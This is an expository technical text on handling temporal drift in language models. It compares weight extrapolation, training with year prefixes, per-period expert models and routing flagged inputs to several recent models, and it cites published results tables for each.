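Suppose a model predicts y = wx, and the best value of w was 1.0 in 2023 and 1.2 in 2024. With α = 1, the formula gives 1.2 + (1.2 − 1.0) = 1.4 for 2025. If the best value is 1.4, the extrapolated model is right and the 2024 model is off by 0.2. If the trend reverses and the best value is 1.1, the extrapolated model is off by 0.3 and the 2024 model by 0.1.

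Extrapolating weights can fail even when the trend continues, because different weights can produce the same output. Suppose the model predicts y = w²x, and the best values of w² are 1.00, 1.44 and 1.96 in successive years. Training might produce w = 1.0 in the first year and w = −1.2 in the second, which fits as well as 1.2 would. Linear extrapolation then gives −1.2 + (−1.2 − 1.0) = −3.4 for the third year, so w² is 11.56 instead of 1.96. Starting each year's training from the previous year's weights makes such jumps less likely.

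In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tested whether extrapolation or any similar method reliably beats keeping the newest model. They used T5 models with 70 million and 770 million parameters to predict and summarise monthly news from 2012 to 2016. They used smaller networks for four tasks from *Wild-Time*: classifying school portraits by sex, headlines by topic, scientific papers by subject and satellite images by land use.

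For most methods, they trained on each period in turn, starting from the previous weights, and tested on later periods. They chose α by checking which value would have worked best for the current period, using only earlier models, so no future data influenced the choice. The table shows average accuracy on the *Wild-Time* tasks.

| Method | Portraits | Headlines | Papers | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
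| Newest model | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Newest model with all weights scaled down | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Training on all the data so far | 92.1% | 69.4% | 42.8% | 32.8% |
| Replay (A-GEM) | 90.2% | 70.3% | 39.4% | 32.0% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 92.8% | 70.1% | 43.2% | 18.0% |
| Best of three methods that seek stable patterns | 90.2% | 68.7% | 41.7% | 31.8% |
| Average of past models | 87.3% | 68.8% | 41.1% | 28.6% |
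| Extrapolation | 81.8% | 66.3% | 40.7% | 12.5% |

No method reliably beat the newest model. Elastic weight consolidation was 0.2 points ahead on portraits, and training on all the data was 0.5 points ahead on satellite images, but both leads are about the size of the variation between runs. Each method was also clearly worse than the newest model on another task. Extrapolation came last on three of the four tasks and second to last on the fourth.

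Extrapolation also did badly on news. Over two future years of news summaries, its perplexity was 9.27, compared with 7.58 for the newest model. Scaling down the newest model's weights by about 4% gave 7.56. Scaling helped slightly more in the second year, when perplexity was 7.59 with it and 7.66 without. Scaling was the only method that never did noticeable harm, but on the *Wild-Time* tasks this was because the best multiplier was 1, which left the model unchanged.

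Madaan and colleagues also checked whether extrapolation failed only because they had chosen α badly. When they tuned α on future summaries, the best value kept changing and was sometimes negative, meaning that a step backwards worked better than a step forwards. The models were small by current standards, but nothing in the results suggests that a larger model's weights would be easier to predict.

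Extrapolation addresses only steady drift, and it can't add a fact that none of the earlier models learned. A team can test it by extrapolating from its own 2023 and 2024 models and comparing the result with the 2024 model on 2025 data. If the method doesn't work, the extrapolated model will usually be less accurate than the 2024 model in the first period after the cutoff.

### Training with dates

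Training text normally includes sentences like "LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers" and "LeBron James plays for the Lakers" without the dates when each was true. Dhingra and colleagues put the year in front of each training example, as in "year: 2014". They trained a T5 model with 737 million parameters this way on news from 2010 to 2018, and another on the same news without dates. They also trained nine models, one for each year, and used the 2018 model for questions about later years.

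All the models were tested on filling in missing names and dates in news sentences, and on facts that change over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. The scores are F1 out of 100.

| Model | News, 2010–2018 | News, 2019–2020 | Facts, 2010–2018 | Facts, 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 30.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Year before each example | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.2 |
| One model per year | 33.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 21.8 |

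The dates mainly raised accuracy overall and did less to slow its decline. On news, the dated model was 1.5 points ahead in the training period and 1.7 ahead afterwards, so its accuracy fell almost as fast. On facts, its lead grew from 1.5 points to 2.4. None of the models correctly predicted facts that changed after 2018. The dated model did better because it kept giving the latest answer it knew, which was still right for facts that hadn't changed. The later years weren't entirely unseen, since T5's original pretraining text ran to April 2019.

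Training with dates can also reduce the training needed for updates. Dhingra and colleagues continued training the date-aware model on an equal mix of 2019 and older news. After 10,000 steps, it performed as well as a date-aware model retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps. The model without dates also learned from the 2019 news, but it lost more accuracy on earlier years.

This method therefore addresses confusion between old and current answers, but the model still needs an update to learn new ones. When the method fails, the model gives an answer that was right at its cutoff, even if the question is about a later year. Missing or wrong dates cause a different error, in which the model gives the correct answer for another year.

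### Separate experts for each period

Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, kept different periods apart by training six models, or experts, each on two years of web pages between 2013 and 2024. For a question about 2018, their system ignores the three experts trained on later pages and combines the probabilities from the other three:

P(next token) = Σ w_k P_k(next token)

The weights w_k add up to 1. If the three experts have equal weights and give a token probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the combined probability is 0.4. A small network can instead learn to give more weight to the most useful expert for each input.

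Faro and colleagues tested the system on 10,063 questions whose answers depend on the year. Its two versions with learned weights scored about 3% higher than ordinary models with around 3 billion parameters. The system's six experts have 480 million parameters each, or about 2.9 billion together, so it is nearly as large as those models when all six are active. On eight general tests, its best version averaged 49.6%, compared with 52.5% for a single 480-million-parameter model trained on all the pages. Each expert had much less data to learn from because the pages were divided among the six.

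All the dated questions fell between 2013 and 2024, the years the training pages covered, so there are no results on data from after the last expert's period. Ignoring later experts prevents a model from using information from the future, which is useful when a team simulates past decisions. It makes no difference to a question about today, because every expert can then contribute. The results for Dhingra and colleagues' single-year models are also discouraging, since their score on news fell by 6.7 points after 2018, compared with less than 3 points for each of the other two models.

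Adding an expert for each new period avoids forgetting because the older experts stay frozen. If the team stops adding experts, the drift matrix will show steady accuracy on past years and lower accuracy on text from after the newest expert's cutoff.

### Sending unusual inputs to several models

Guo, Hu and Yang (2023), in *Predict the Future from the Past?*, combined recent models only on inputs that the newest one seemed likely to get wrong. They used 418,893 posts from 2014 to 2016 on StockTwits, a social network for investors, to predict whether each author expected prices to rise or fall. Each month they updated BERT on new posts, then tested it on posts from that month and the next.

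The detector was a small network that used BERT's representation of a post. It was trained on posts that an older model misclassified but the model from the post's own month classified correctly. In testing, it caught 86% of such errors, but only 23% of the posts it flagged were real errors.

For flagged posts, the system replaced the newest model's answer with a weighted sum of predictions from the three most recent monthly models. The researchers call this an autoregressive step, after a statistical method that predicts the next value in a series from earlier ones. False warnings do less harm here than they can with reserved adversarial weights, because the newest model still contributes to the answer.

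With both steps, BERT's F1 score on the next month's posts rose from 78.07 to 78.70, and its drop from one month to the next shrank from 2.05 points to 1.42. RoBERTa gained 0.36 points, and FinBERT, a model for financial text, gained 0.65.

Guo and colleagues didn't test the two steps separately. The detector only chooses which posts go to the other models, so it can't improve an answer by itself. Using all three models on every post would show whether that choice helps. The smaller monthly loss is also hard to interpret, because the researchers applied the method only to the next month's posts. Combining models might also have raised the current month's score, in which case the loss might not have shrunk.

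This approach could help with gradual drift if an older model still recognises a pattern that the newest no longer does. It is unlikely to help after a sudden change that none of the three models was trained on. The detector may then flag many more posts while accuracy on those posts stays low, so a team should label a sample of them and check whether the combined answers are more accurate than the newest model's.
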